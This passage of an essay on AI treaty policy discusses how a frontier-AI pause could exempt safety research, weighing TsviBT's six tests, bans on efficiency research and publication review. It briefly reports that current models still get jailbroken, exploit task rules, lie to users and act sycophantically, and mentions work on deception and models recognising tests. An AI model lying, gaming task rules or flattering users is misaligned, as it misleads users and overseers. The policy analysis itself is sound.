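Every rule would allow most interpretability research and dangerous-capability evaluations, because they seldom require making a model better at anything. Governments could exempt both with little argument. They would still have to monitor how the results were used, since people have designed new models using tests that came from interpretability research. Kapelko notes that there is no agreed way to tell which interpretability research mainly helps safety. A ban on fine-tuning would weaken evaluations, because evaluators often have to fine-tune a model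 to find out the worst it can do.

The other four usually involve training, so a rule that allowed only frozen models would stop nearly all of them, while a purpose rule would allow all of them.

### TsviBT's six tests

A reader who posts as TsviBT, and who asked Scher for a definition that could work in practice, approached the problem from the other side. He wanted a category that would capture most research toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and still be politically possible. He suggested six tests, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones:

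1. Researchers must declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. Something as broad as predicting text would not count.
2. They may not search very rich spaces of possible algorithms, or make existing searches much richer or faster.
3. They must show, by removing parts of the system, that it depends on knowledge of its own field.
4. The system is banned if other researchers can copy it into another field and it works well there.
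5. It is banned if a red team can use it to do certain forbidden things.
6. Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be particular to their field.

The MIRI draft permits applied research, and these tests would help identify companies that label capabilities work as applied. A general-purpose assistant for chemists would probably fail the first and fourth tests. But most alignment research on language models would fail them too, since a method for making a model honest is valuable because it works in medicine, law and every other field. The treaty could use these tests for applied AI, but it would need a different rule for safety research.

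The fifth test is the easiest to adapt. A red team could compare a model before and after a safety project, and officials could reject the new version if it could do something on the forbidden list that the old one couldn't. This would be a measured-effect rule aimed at the most dangerous abilities, so it might miss an ordinary gain in reasoning or coding.

TsviBT also warned that a committee in charge of the definition could easily pretend to have drawn a good line. He thought the committee would probably go wrong, because so many people would press it for fewer restrictions. It might keep the first test, for example, but accept "software engineering" as a specific task. Companies could then legally train much better general-purpose models without any change to the treaty's wording. A numerical limit is harder to loosen unnoticed, since everyone can see when a committee changes 10²³ to 10²⁴.

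### What the ban has to reach

To prevent capability gains from qualifying for the safety exemption, a ban would have to cover training that produces a stronger general-purpose model, improvements in efficiency, and the publication or transfer of methods that lead to either. It would have to apply regardless of the researchers' purpose, as the nuclear test ban prohibits nuclear explosions for any purpose.

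A ban on training stronger models should define "stronger" by comparison with the best model that existed when the treaty began. If officials instead compared each new model with the last one they had approved, many small gains could add up to a large one. With the fixed comparison, a safety team could repair a weaker model without breaking the rule, even if the repair made it somewhat more capable. The comparison should include the model's tools and instructions, since improving these can make a model more capable without changing its parameters.

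If a ban only stopped models from going beyond the frontier, safety teams could still find ways to reach the frontier with fewer chips, which would help anyone with a hidden cluster. The ban therefore has to cover efficiency research, including work that makes models much cheaper to run, as InstructGPT did.

A team that makes such a discovery by accident should report it, as under the MIRI draft, and keep it from spreading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that officials review papers before publication, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a precedent, since it lets the government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Reviewers would also have to check public code repositories, where computer scientists often share work long before they write a paper. This part of the ban would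 leak more than the others, because a valuable algorithm may be simple enough to explain in one conversation.

These rules, if applied strictly, could forbid alignment research that succeeded. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may themselves hold back capability, because researchers can't make good use of a system they can't control. Solving those problems might immediately make existing models more useful for everything, including building their successors. The treaty would need a way to preserve such a method but withhold it until governments had decided whether to end the pause.

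The rules would work better together than alone. Anyone could study frozen models. Teams could fine-tune existing models with listed methods, up to a yearly cap on computation. New methods would go to the international laboratory, where officials would measure how the methods affected capability and decide what to release. The coding company could still learn something, but would have trouble using it to build a stronger model.

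### Whether existing models would be enough

Under such a ban, safety researchers would have no new frontier models to study. Amodei's remark about the models of 2023 suggests this could be a serious loss. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in much more advanced systems. If they are right, researchers could spend decades on today's models without encountering the problems that matter most.

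But Scher and colleagues add that humanity might not be able to recover from a failure at that level. A team that trained a stronger model to look for those problems would be taking the risk the pause was meant to prevent. It would also have to stop anyone from stealing the model, and Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model would be far more expensive than not training it.

Safety researchers also have plenty left to do on existing models. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues listed several easier problems that developers had tried hard to solve and failed. Models could still be jailbroken, exploited the rules of their tasks, and lied to users. The incidents of 2026 suggest that more capable models still had such problems. Researchers have also had little time with each generation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers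 have half as long to use each one for safety work. A pause would let them spend years on the same models and repeat one another's experiments to find out which results were real.

The correlations in *Safetywashing* could help safety researchers choose problems. Ren and colleagues advise them to work on flaws that stronger models will still have, and to leave those that scaling will fix. By that standard, TruthfulQA would be a poor choice and sycophancy a good one, because sycophancy was worse in the more capable models and researchers can already study it in existing ones. The correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, so researchers should repeat the measurements before basing long-term plans on them.

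Nobody has shown how many years of useful work remain. Researchers may exhaust the existing tests before they solve the problems, as perhaps happened in Chen and colleagues' work on deception. Researchers could write better tests, but at some point they might genuinely need a stronger model.

For the first several years, the case for staying with existing models seems stronger. A team studying jailbreaks, for example, hardly needs a more capable model while jailbreaks still work on the present one. Later, the treaty could require any team that wanted a new model to state its research question and show that it couldn't answer that question using existing models. A study of how models behave once they can recognise every test might qualify, and officials could then ask how small a model would be enough.
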